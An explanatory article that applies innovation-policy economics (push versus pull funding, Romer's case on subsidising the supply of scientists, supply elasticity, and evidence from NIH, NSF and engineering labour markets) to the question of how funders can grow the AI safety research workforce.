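# Push and pull mechanisms for growing the AI safety research workforce

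## What push and pull mean in AI safety recruitment

AI safety research is technical work on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside neural networks and look for safeguards that still hold as models become more capable. Few people do this work, and funders who want more researchers can spend their money in two broad ways. They can use push mechanisms, such as courses, training stipends and mentoring, to help people become able to do the research, or pull mechanisms, such as jobs, salaries, grants and prizes, to reward people for doing it.

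A funder uses push when it pays to prepare someone for AI safety research, and pull when it pays on condition that they do the research. A sponsored course on AI risk is push, because a student who takes it and then becomes a patent lawyer keeps everything the funder gave her, even though the funder gets no research from her. A job at a safety organisation is pull, because a scientist who turns it down receives no salary from it. The distinction does not depend on the amount of money, who pays it, or the recipient's age.

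### Where the terms come from

The terms "push" and "pull" come from innovation policy, which studies how governments and donors can speed up useful inventions. *Market Shaping Accelerator coming soon* (2023), a prospectus from the University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab, gives the usual distinction between push funding, such as research grants, which pays for inputs, and pull funding, which rewards outputs and outcomes.

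A vaccine programme shows how pull funding works. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the terms, which they helped design. A firm signed a ten-year contract to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. If it promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the projected need of 200 million, it secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a top-up on its early sales. A firm with no vaccine to sell would have received nothing. Three vaccines qualified, and the programme has reached more than 150 million children.

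This appealed to the sponsors because they did not have to guess which firm would succeed. Even so, Kremer and colleagues describe pull funding as a supplement to research grants, not a substitute, and one of the three vaccines, from the Serum Institute of India, also received substantial push funding. Economists have not settled when each works better, and the Sloan Foundation (2025) has granted Snyder $966,417 to study that question.

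When the terms are applied to recruitment instead of vaccines, the result a funder wants is a researcher at work rather than a supply of doses. An innovation economist would class a project grant as push, because it pays for effort regardless of the findings. In recruitment, the same grant is pull, because people receive it only if they commit to doing the research.

Some writers on AI safety draw the line elsewhere. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, classes salaries at AI companies and grants to academics as push and reserves pull for payments that depend on outcomes. *AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise contrasts paying up front with paying afterwards for the work that made the most progress. This usage suits a funder who wants to buy the solution to a known problem, but it works poorly for recruitment because it puts nearly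 every job in the field in the same category as an introductory course, which hides the choice between training a student and hiring a scientist. *Industrializing a small field* reverses the labels, calling fellowships pull and research bounties push. Because usage varies, it is safer to go by the condition attached to the money than by the label.

### Six career stages

How a funder can help someone depends on how close they are to doing independent research. At the introduction stage, people learn which risks concern AI safety researchers and why, usually through a short course or a university group. Those who continue need the technical skills to train a language model, run experiments on it and study its internal workings. They typically learn these at a bootcamp, a full-time course lasting some weeks, and a stipend may let an undergraduate study instead of taking a summer job. The next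 stage is mentored research, in which a person works on a research question under an experienced researcher, for some months in a fellowship or for several years as a doctoral student. They become independent researchers when they get a first job or, if they work alone, a project grant.

The remaining two stages are for people further into their careers. An experienced entrant comes from another field, perhaps as a security engineer or a professor of statistics, with most of the technical skill but little knowledge of AI safety's problems. Recruiters usually offer these people a job, though companies and training bodies have begun to offer short paid placements too. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a residency of six weeks to six months at the AI company Anthropic for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. A senior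 lead decides what others should work on and supervises them. To attract senior leads, funders typically offer a director's salary or a grant large enough to run a group.

Few people pass through all six. An experienced entrant can get a job in the field within a year of first hearing about it, while an undergraduate may need several years.

### Sorting the instruments

The table applies the test to eight common instruments.

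| Instrument | Usual career stage | What the recipient must do to get the money or the place | Push or pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Introduction | Enrol and attend | Push |
| Bootcamp | Technical skills | Win a place and attend | Push |
| Undergraduate stipend | Introduction or technical skills | Study, or try a small project | Push |
| PhD fellowship | Mentored research | Stay enrolled and, under some terms, keep to a safety topic | Mixed |
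| Mentored fellowship | Mentored research | Work on a research project under a mentor | Mixed |
| Project grant | First job onwards | Carry out the proposed research | Pull |
| Salaried job | First job onwards | Do the research for as long as the job lasts | Pull |
| Prize | Open to all, in practice people who can already do research | Submit work that meets the criteria | Pull |

Pull instruments differ in who bears the risk of failure. An employer pays for a year of research even if it leads nowhere, while a prize sponsor pays only for success. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes prize competitions as "pay-for-success" arrangements that shift the risk of failure to the participants. A prize therefore counts as pull under both the recruitment test and the stricter test of innovation policy, while a salary passes only the recruitment test. The difference in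 risk matters to anyone who cannot afford to work for months without guaranteed pay.

Mentored fellowships mix push and pull because fellows learn and produce work at the same time. The programmes on Larkin's map pay a stipend or cover costs, and participants finish having done real work. As in a job, a fellow who stops turning up can expect to lose the place. But as with a course, the fellow has no obligations after the last day, and the funder mostly hopes for the career that follows.

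PhD funding also combines push and pull, but over a longer period. Doctoral students spend much of the early part learning and much of the later part writing papers. How much the funding acts as pull depends on its terms. If students keep a fellowship only while working on a safety thesis, the funder is buying research as well as training. A fellowship that allows any topic pays to train a scientist who might never work on safety.

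One way to handle such cases is to count the research and the later career separately. The funder buys the research that a fellow completes during the programme, while any later career is an effect of the training. Ignoring the research makes fellowships look more expensive than they are, and counting each fellow as a new researcher twice, once during the programme and again on taking a job, makes them look too cheap.

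A well-paid fellowship also influences people who have not yet joined it. An undergraduate who hears of one has a reason to teach herself the prerequisites at her own expense. For her, the fellowship is a distant reward, even though the people who run it think of themselves as trainers.

### The size of the field and who pays

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025. It puts the growth at 3,000 per cent, which works out at roughly 50 per cent a year. The 2017 figure is based on an estimate by Benjamin Todd and the 2025 figure on counts by Stephen McAleese, so part of the growth could come from a difference in method. The 2025 figure also includes people in policy and other non-technical work, so the research workforce is smaller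 than that total.

The number of people being trained is large compared with that total. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Some fellows may attend more than one programme, and others may already work in the field. Even with a generous allowance for both, one year's fellows could outnumber all the technical researchers in the 2025 count.

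Philanthropic funders pay for much of the training and for many research grants. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the largest funder of AI safety work. Longview Philanthropy also supports fellowships, university groups and similar projects. Their budgets may grow soon. 80,000 Hours thinks a stock-market listing of Anthropic could plausibly lead to a surge in donations to the field, though this is far from guaranteed.

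AI companies pay for safety work mainly through salaries, and outsiders don't know exactly how many safety staff they employ. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources, after the companies declined to supply figures. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said the estimate was too low. Glass.ai also used a wide definition of safety, which included protecting users from psychological harm, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the 80,000 Hours total. The same companies are the field's strongest competitors for staff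 because, as 80,000 Hours points out, they can pay people millions of dollars to make AI more capable. Philanthropists may therefore train gifted engineers who end up doing that work.

Governments employ researchers directly, at bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments also have long experience with prizes. CSET counted 607 competitions on all subjects that US federal agencies sponsored between 2020 and 2025.

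### Who would have entered anyway, and when does the research begin?

Any comparison of push and pull has to answer both questions, and headcounts are not enough to answer either. BlueDot Impact, for example, runs introductory courses. According to 80,000 Hours, these have reached over 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full time. Some of those 1,000 were already heading into the field. 80,000 Hours allows for this by assuming that the courses made each person around 10 per cent more likely to join, which credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. The estimate is proportional to that assumed figure, so 3 per cent would give about 30 careers and 30 per cent about 300. The cost per additional researcher would be ten times higher in the first case than in the second.

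Survey answers narrow the range only a little. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent named a specific recruiting or training project among the most important factors in their choice of path. But the survey left out people who never entered the field, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

The effect of pull funding is also hard to measure. A salary can go to someone who would have done the research for less, or who leaves another safety team to take the job, and a prize can reward a paper that its author would have written anyway. Kremer and colleagues concede that they lack a valid counterfactual for the $1.5 billion pneumococcal vaccine commitment, even with a decade of records. They instead compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international alliance supported over a similar period without such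 a commitment. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. Funders of AI safety training are unlikely to have a comparison as good as this one.

Programs that recruit the same number of researchers can differ in how soon those researchers produce useful work. A second-year undergraduate who takes an introductory course may still have a degree, a bootcamp and a fellowship ahead of her, and four or five years can pass before she produces research that anyone uses. A machine-learning scientist who accepts a job offer may produce useful research within months. The scientist's work can apply to the systems that companies are building now, while the student's will apply to later systems, possibly over a much longer career. If a funder spends the same amount per additional researcher on each, dividing spending by the number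 of recruits treats the two as equal. A fair comparison also needs to account for when each person's research starts and how much a delay matters.

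## The economics of subsidising training or subsidising jobs

A government that wants more scientific research can pay universities to train scientists or pay companies to employ them. Paul Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that the United States had spent twenty years on the wrong option. He said that tax credits and research grants had increased companies' demand for scientists, while nobody asked whether universities would train more. Later economists still start from this chapter when they make the case for push funding.

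### When the number of researchers is fixed

Romer begins with a simplification: research money buys nothing except the time of scientists and engineers. Total spending on research, E, then equals the number of researchers, N, multiplied by their average wage, w:

E = N × w

If a subsidy leads companies to spend 10 per cent more on researchers, either the number of researchers or their pay has to rise. If the number can't rise, because training takes years and everyone who has the training already works in research, employers will compete for the same people until pay has gone up by the full 10 per cent. The researchers will earn more but do no more research than before.

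Any single company will see a different result, because it can use a grant to hire ten more engineers and truthfully report that the grant paid for ten new research jobs. But the engineers came from other companies, which now employ ten fewer. Evaluations can miss this too. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, notes that the usual statistical methods remove any change that affects all firms in the same year, such as a general rise in scientists' pay.

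Romer considers raising US research spending by 1 per cent of GDP, which was about $100 billion a year when he wrote. At $200,000 to hire and equip each worker, spending this would require roughly 500,000 more people in research.

This objection differs from the familiar one that companies take subsidies for work they would have done anyway. Romer accepts that each dollar of the US research tax credit seems to lead to about one more dollar of reported research spending, though some of that may be relabelled ordinary spending. Even if all the extra research spending is genuine, it can still go to higher wages. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that a significant part of US government research spending went to higher wages.

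Romer answers three defences of job subsidies. The first is that companies also spend the money on equipment, which manufacturers can supply in any quantity. He replies that a government that wants companies to buy more equipment should subsidise only equipment. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending in the 1990s. The second defence is that grants can move scientists to better projects even if they create no new scientists. Romer doubts that officials choose projects better than the market does, and a tax credit open to every firm doesn't direct money to particular projects. The third defence is the hardest to dismiss. It holds that higher pay will eventually draw more students into science.

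### Why Romer doubted that universities would respond

The share of the US labour force working as scientists and engineers in research grew from about 0.3 per cent in 1950 to 0.8 per cent in the late 1960s. It then showed no strong trend for decades, although employers kept paying more for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Romer looked to universities to explain why the share had stopped growing.

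He thought students had little idea what scientists earned, which would make it hard for them to respond to a pay rise. His research assistant began applications to the top ten American graduate departments in each of six science and engineering subjects, and asked for information about graduates' pay. None of the 60 departments supplied any, even after a second request, but seven of the top ten business schools included it in their first packet.

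Others wanted to study science but didn't complete a science degree. Among white students entering university, 12 per cent planned to major in natural science and 9 per cent in engineering, but only 8 and 5 per cent of those graduating had majored in them. Minority students dropped out of these subjects at a higher rate. Romer blamed the incentives of general universities, which employ a fixed set of professors and face internal pressure to keep the relative sizes of departments the same. Science departments can limit their teaching loads by grading strictly, while other departments attract students by grading generously. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English, though harder material could explain some of that gap.

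American universities awarded about as many computer science degrees in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, although the personal computer and the internet had arrived in between. Foreign students responded much more than Americans. Between 1986 and 1995, annual science and engineering doctorates rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 among US citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 among non-citizens. Master's degrees in engineering grew by about 70 per cent between 1981 and 1995, and Romer suggests that departments expanded these courses because they could keep part of the fees.

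His evidence makes a weak response by American undergraduates plausible, but it doesn't measure how many more would have studied science if pay had risen by a given amount. The response may also have been slow instead of absent, and a funder with a deadline would struggle to tell the difference. Kuehn and Salzman describe such a lag among American engineers, where supply trails demand because degrees are long and tightly prescribed.

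### Grants, exams and fellowships

Romer proposed three programmes to raise the share of 24-year-old Americans with a science or engineering degree from 5.4 to 8 per cent by 2010, which meant about 100,000 more such degrees a year.

The first programme would pay universities to award more science degrees. He thought a budget of $1 billion a year, or about $10,000 for each additional degree, would be enough to make them stop discouraging science students. Universities might instead relabel other degrees as science or lower their standards. His second programme, a set of national exams modelled on the tests American high-school students take for college credit, would let the government and employers check what graduates knew.

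The third was a three-year graduate fellowship of $20,000 a year, which the student could use at any university and in any field of science or engineering. Supporting 50,000 fellows at a time would cost another $1 billion a year. Together the grants and fellowships would roughly match the $2 billion to $2.5 billion that Romer estimated the government was spending on tax credits and grants for companies.

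He also designed the fellowship as an experiment. More than 100,000 high-school students passed an advanced calculus exam each year. The government would offer fellowships to a random selection of them, on condition that they first took a science or engineering degree. Comparing the selected students with those who received no offer would show how many had chosen science because of the money. The BlueDot estimate has no comparison group.

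The $10,000 is the cost per additional degree. If one in five of the additional graduates went into research, the cost per additional researcher would be $50,000, excluding the cost of graduate school. An AI safety funder has to adjust a course provider's cost per participant in the same way.

### When pay brings in some new people

Van Reenen thinks a completely fixed supply of American research workers is unlikely, especially given immigration, though he agrees that their numbers are hard to raise quickly. Economists measure how supply responds to pay with the supply elasticity, e, the percentage rise in the number of researchers available when pay rises by one per cent. Romer's fixed supply is an extreme case, with e = 0.

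For small changes, the percentage growth in spending is the growth in researchers plus the growth in pay. Pay has to rise by 1/e per cent to attract each additional one per cent of researchers, so spending has to grow by (1 + 1/e) per cent. Turning this round gives

growth in researchers = e/(1 + e) × growth in spending

With e = 0.5, the fraction is one third, so a 10 per cent increase in spending buys about 3.3 per cent more researchers and the remaining 6.7 per cent goes into higher pay.

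The same reasoning gives the cost of one more hire. Imagine 100 researchers who each earn $200,000, and an elasticity of 2. To attract one more person, which is a 1 per cent increase, employers must raise pay by 0.5 per cent, to $201,000. The newcomer costs $201,000. If everyone must get the new wage, the other 100 researchers receive $1,000 more each, which adds $100,000. The total is about $300,000 a year for one additional researcher. In general, the cost is

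w × (1 + 1/e)

The table works through several elasticities. These are illustrations, not estimates for AI safety or any other field.

| Supply elasticity (e) | More researchers from 10% more spending | Rise in pay | Yearly cost of one more hire when pay is $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | No sum is enough |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.7% | $600,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | $400,000 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.3% | $300,000 |
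| 5 | 8.3% | 1.7% | $240,000 |

The last column describes all the employers in a field combined, or one funder large enough to raise pay across it. A charity that hires one person among several hundred hardly affects anyone else's salary, so its cost stays close to $200,000. An employer can also avoid raising everyone's pay by giving new hires a signing bonus, at least until existing staff learn of it. Raises benefit the researchers who receive them and may keep some from leaving, but they buy no additional research from those who would have stayed anyway.

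The formula also sets a limit on how much training is worth. Suppose a course brings in someone who is willing to work at the existing salary and would otherwise never have entered the field. Employers gain a researcher without raising everyone's pay. With an elasticity of 2, that saves them $100,000 for each year the person works, so training is worth up to that much per year of work gained. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is $400,000. Neither figure includes the cost of waiting for the training to finish.

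Economists disagree about how much the supply of researchers in general responds to pay. Goolsbee calls it "quite inelastic", while *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, a study of business research across OECD countries, found that subsidies raised employment substantially as well as pay.

### How far the argument applies to AI safety

Romer treats moving a scientist between employers as a failure, because the country still does the same amount of research. But an AI safety funder usually wants such moves. If an engineer leaves an advertising software company to test language models for dangerous abilities, safety research gains a person even though the world has no more engineers. The move achieves nothing only if she came from another safety team where her work was equally useful.

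So the supply of safety researchers can be elastic even if the total number of machine-learning researchers is fixed. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers work on technical AI safety, so growing the field by 10 per cent would take only 60 more.

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for such people at firms that sell machine-learning consulting. They found 403 firms with about 3.27 million employees and used keyword filters and language models to assess employees' LinkedIn profiles. Their central estimate was that 1,121 people were capable of technical machine-learning research, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. Sixty recruits would be about 5 per cent of the central estimate, which excludes people at universities and AI companies.

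Some of these firms can already do safety work. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, including some outside their list of 403, and received 20 applications. Eight companies then spent three days on a real research task, extending an existing codebase with a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge in stages. Three earned a recommendation for technical safety work and two earned a conditional one. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, though two companies did the trial for free. A funder can contract with such a firm without persuading anyone to change careers.

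The study shows that capable people exist outside the field, but it doesn't measure supply elasticity, because nobody varied the pay to see how many more firms would apply. Profiles are also a rough guide to skill. When Schons and colleagues tried their method on Anthropic, it found nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees. They call this implausibly low and attribute it partly to settings designed for consultancies.

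How elastic supply is also depends on how other employers react. If safety organisations offer higher pay and AI companies match it, the result is closer to Romer's, and the same people earn more. AI companies may not notice a few dozen hires a year, but they would probably notice a campaign to hire several hundred of the best researchers, and the companies most likely to lose staff have far more money than any charity to spend on matching offers.

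It takes longer to increase the number of senior safety researchers, because they need years of experience. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the technical field at about 300 people in 2022, so, leaving aside those who have since left, only a few hundred people can have four years of full-time experience in it. A higher salary may bring back someone who left or keep someone from leaving, but mostly it will move senior researchers from one safety organisation to another. For this group, Romer's assumption of a fixed N is close to the truth in the short run.

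This limits what a funder gains from the more elastic supply of engineers. Schons and colleagues found that even highly competent consultancies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the research direction. Suppose one senior researcher can direct five engineers, and all the field's senior researchers are fully occupied. A funder who hires 50 more engineers then has to find ten more senior researchers or accept that engineers will get less guidance. Employers report a shortage of mentors for much the same reason.

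Romer's point about equipment also needs adjusting. Many safety experiments need a lot of computing power, so a larger budget may let the same researcher do more. His advice still holds, though, because a funder who wants that result can pay for the computing directly without changing salaries.

### Why training and jobs need each other

Training subsidies can run into the opposite problem to the one Romer described, a fixed number of jobs rather than a fixed number of people. If a field has money for exactly 600 posts at set salaries, and a funder trains 200 more people, the field still has 600 researchers. Better candidates may win some of the posts, but 200 people will have to look for work elsewhere.

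Something similar happened in American science. In the early 1980s, about 17,000 people who had received science or engineering doctorates within the previous three years worked in universities, and about half had faculty jobs. By 1995 there were 23,000, but still only roughly 8,500 had faculty jobs. The whole increase was in temporary research posts and other positions. In the life sciences, the share without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering five or six years after the doctorate rose from 11 per cent in 1973 to 39 per cent in 1995. Romer explains that federal research grants paid for graduate students as assistants, so universities trained more scientists whenever they got more research money, whether or not anyone would later employ them. He still wanted more training, but for jobs in companies.

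When pay can adjust, both kinds of funding do some good. Let s be the percentage by which training increases the number of people willing and able to do the research at existing pay. The earlier formula becomes

growth in researchers = (e × growth in spending + s)/(1 + e)

If e is again 0.5 and funders spend 10 per cent more on salaries without training more people, they get 3.3 per cent more researchers, at higher pay. If they train 10 per cent more people and keep the salary budget fixed, they get 6.7 per cent more researchers, at lower pay. If they do both, they get 10 per cent more researchers at the same pay. With an elasticity of 2, the extra salary spending adds 6.7 per cent and the extra training 3.3 per cent, because training adds less when a modest raise would have drawn people in anyway.

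In this formula the two effects add up. Each would make the other more effective only if there were a limit, such as a fixed number of posts or of qualified people. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) built a model of the whole economy with several such limits. People in the model differ in talent, family money and how much they like research. They need a doctorate to become researchers, and universities have a fixed number of places, which go to the most talented applicants who can afford to study. Akcigit and colleagues fitted the model to Danish records that link IQ scores, parents' incomes, education and patents.

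They then modelled spending the same sum, about a quarter of one per cent of GDP, on each of three policies. Subsidising companies' research raised the growth rate by 6.4 per cent of its original level, subsidising the cost of education raised it by 9.6 per cent, and paying for more doctoral places raised it by 3.8 per cent. The education subsidy did best because 2 per cent of the population in the model had the talent and the wish to do research but couldn't afford the training, twice as many as became researchers. A stipend costs the same for each of them, whereas drawing people away from well-paid jobs costs more the more gifted they are. New doctoral places did worst because they went to less talented applicants. After Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes from 2002, the average IQ of new students fell by about six percentile points over ten years, as the model had predicted.

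The best mix depended on the budget. With a budget of up to 0.6 per cent of GDP, all the money should go to education subsidies. At 1 per cent, 58 per cent should go to education and 42 per cent to companies' research. At 2 per cent, education should get 35 per cent, companies' research 46 per cent and new places 19 per cent. So a funder with little money may do best to fund only push or only pull until it has dealt with the most serious obstacle, even if the two complement each other.

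In the model, research subsidies (pull) work almost at once because existing researchers buy more equipment, while education subsidies (push) take about nine years to overtake them. In *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, a review of the evidence, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) similarly conclude that tax credits and direct funding seem most productive in the short run, and training or admitting more scientists in the longer run.

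The Danish percentages don't apply to AI safety, where courses can last weeks or years and many recruits already have the technical training, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. In the model, education subsidies achieve nothing in a society where everyone can already afford to study, because those who want a research career will pursue one anyway. Likewise, a stipend for AI safety training adds no researcher if it goes to a student who has savings and a firm plan to enter the field.

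## How scientists in other fields responded to pay, stipends and grants

Extra money for a field can bring in new researchers (entry), persuade working scientists to change topic (switching), or raise the pay of those already there. If a foundation puts $10 million into research on detecting deception in language models, a mathematics student who had planned to work at a bank might apply for a PhD instead, a professor might give up image recognition to study deception, and someone already studying deception might get a raise.

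Economists have studied whether funding in other sciences draws students into a field, draws in professors from other fields, or raises the pay of researchers already there. People often quote an estimate of one of these effects as if it described another. The difference matters to an AI safety funder because only the first two add researchers to the field.

None of the studies described here are randomized experiments. The better ones rely on budgeting accidents that gave some scientists or research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The rest compare years of high and low pay, when other things were also changing.

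### Government spending and scientists' wages

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee used a large monthly US government survey of households' jobs and earnings to examine how scientists' pay changed with federal research spending. Pay rose significantly with spending, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

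Goolsbee (1998) concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If an evaluation credits a programme with 150 additional researchers and the estimate is 50 per cent too high, the true number is 100, and the money assumed to have funded the other 50 went to higher pay.

Employers without federal money had to pay the higher wages too. A private laboratory with a fixed budget then employs fewer scientists, so Goolsbee argues that government funding directly crowds out private invention. A big AI safety funder could have the same effect on small organisations it doesn't support. If its grants let some employers raise salaries by a fifth, the others have to find the money elsewhere or lose staff.

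Wage data can't distinguish a slow response from no response, because pay rises at first in both cases. Researchers have to track students to tell the two apart.

### The price of changing a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, often lets scientists propose their own topics. It also issues calls for work on subjects it has chosen, such as brain tumours in children or treatments for opioid abuse, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic.

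Myers first measured how far each scientist would have to move from their earlier research to work on the subject of a funding call. Software compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers and gave a high score if both often used the same rare terms. He then looked at who applied. If a scientist ignores $3 million for a distant subject but competes for $2 million close to her own, that gives some indication of how much funding she would give up to avoid the move. Myers combined many such choices in a statistical model that also accounted for the number of competitors a scientist could expect.

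Myers found that a topic shift of one standard deviation, which he calls small, required a fourfold increase in expected grant money. In an example based on the online appendix, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average. According to Myers, she would need four times the expected funding to choose the average project over the close one, a difference most outsiders would struggle to see as a change of topic.

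The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the same shift at an extra $1 million a year. If that extra $1 million quadruples the total, the starting amount was about $333,000. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) says that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before changing 30 per cent of her work. That is much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. Because the estimate is for expected money, an applicant with an even chance of winning would need a grant of about $8 million.

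Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended much more on how close a call was to their own work than on its budget. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applications, but the effect was far smaller.

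Changing subject can be expensive for scientists because single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. Specialists who change also lose some of the advantage of years of training, and scientists have preferences about what they study. Grant money mostly pays to run a laboratory, so an extra $4 million in grants is a much weaker personal incentive than an extra $4 million in salary.

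The choice of topics may have raised the estimate. NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls for topics where they had no active grants, and scientists may already have been avoiding those topics. Pressure from Congress may have lowered the estimate, since patient groups tend to lobby for diseases where research looks promising.

Myers also compared NIH applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but had different chances of winning. The chances differ because one panel judges the science, but the money comes from separate institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, with their own budgets. He found that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

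However, the published paper estimates that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. In his summary, Myers adds that he knows of no grant meant solely to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus, because funders nearly always expect new research in return. Such a grant would be push funding for someone late in a career, paying a professor to learn a new subject whether or not she later published in it.

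### What happened when demand for engineers rose

After decades of hiring few petroleum engineers, the American oil industry suddenly needed many more early this century and raised starting pay. The number of petroleum engineering graduates began to rise within two to three years, and by 2015 it was five times the 2005–06 level. These findings come from research by Salzman, Leonard Lynn and Daniel Kuehn, which Freeman and Salzman (2018) describe in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*.

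This is evidence against Romer's view, which doubted that students knew enough about pay, or that universities were flexible enough, for supply to respond. Petroleum engineering may be an unusually favourable case, since students can easily find out what one industry pays for one degree. But it shows that students and departments can both respond quickly when the reward is clear.

Too many students also entered petroleum engineering. Two of the leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, tried to limit their numbers because they feared a glut, but other departments admitted more students. Universities produced more petroleum engineers than the industry was hiring, just as falling oil prices reduced demand further. Freeman had described this pattern in 1971 with a cobweb model. In this model, high pay attracts students, who graduate together some years later and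 push pay down, which discourages the next group. The longer the training takes, the harder it is for students to guess what the market will be like when they finish.

Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003. Universities built laboratories and took on more doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but the budget stopped growing as many of these people began to seek their own grants. The share of applications that the NIH funded fell from about 30 per cent at the end of the doubling to about 20 per cent three years later. Young scientists had to compete with established ones whose laboratories had grown during the doubling. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had been rising since the 1980s, and the doubling did not reverse the trend. We can't tell from these figures alone how the same people would have fared with steadier growth, but they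 give funders reason to be cautious about planning a large increase for only a few years.

Energy research offers a better test, because budgets varied from one technology to another. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) compared what the US Department of Energy requested for each technology with what Congress gave it. The two amounts can differ for reasons that have little to do with science. For instance, an appropriations committee member may favour a laboratory in their own state, or a sudden defence need may use up the money. In 2011 Congress funded a fossil-fuel programme that the department hadn't proposed.

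Some of these differences were predictable, so Dugoua and colleagues estimated what Congress would usually have given, based on the request, the parties in power and whether the technology was a fossil fuel. They treated the remaining differences as close to random and compared them with the number of PhD dissertations on each technology. In their preliminary results, 10 per cent more accumulated funding led to about 2 to 4 per cent more dissertations. This is a response to research budgets rather than pay, so it is not a supply elasticity.

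Each additional dissertation cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million. This is a poor guide to the cost of training a scientist, because the same budgets also paid for research. They produced additional patents at an estimated $1 million to $2.5 million each, and each estimate seems to attribute the whole budget to either dissertations or patents alone.

The dissertation count combines new entrants with students who switched topics. Dugoua and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for energy terms, so a student who wrote about solar cells but would otherwise have written about computer chips counts as an addition. The search was also inaccurate when checked against the official technology codes on patents. It found only 36 per cent of energy patents, and 62 per cent of the patents it picked out were about energy.

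### Fellowships and early exposure

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has paid graduate students through its Graduate Research Fellowships since 1952. The value of a fellowship relative to what college graduates earn has changed a great deal since then. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, used these changes and the records of more than 200,000 applicants up to 2004 to study how students responded. When the stipend rose by 10 per cent, the number of applications rose by 8 to 10 per cent.

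A larger stipend also improved the quality of the winners, because it attracted more applicants and panels chose mainly on academic skill. When the foundation gave out more fellowships instead, the average measured skill of the winners fell. But Freeman and colleagues concluded that there were enough good applicants for the foundation to give out considerably more fellowships without much loss of quality. This was partly because in the 2000s it gave about a third as many fellowships per science and engineering graduate as it had between the 1950s and the 1970s.

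A funder with extra money has to choose between paying each fellow more and paying for more fellows. The NSF receives nearly 14,000 applications a year and awards about 2,000 fellowships. On the 2009 estimates, a 10 per cent higher stipend would bring in another 1,100 to 1,400 applications, but the NSF would still award only about 2,000 fellowships. If the stipend were $40,000, the increase would cost $8 million a year, enough for 200 more fellowships at the old rate.

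Applications don't show how many people entered science because of the money. Some students may have planned a doctorate anyway and applied because the fellowship had become better than their other options. Freeman and colleagues think that higher stipends could attract some outstanding students who would otherwise choose other careers. Finding out how many would require tracking applicants for years, including those who didn't win. Romer's proposal to offer fellowships by lottery would have made it possible to compare them with the winners.

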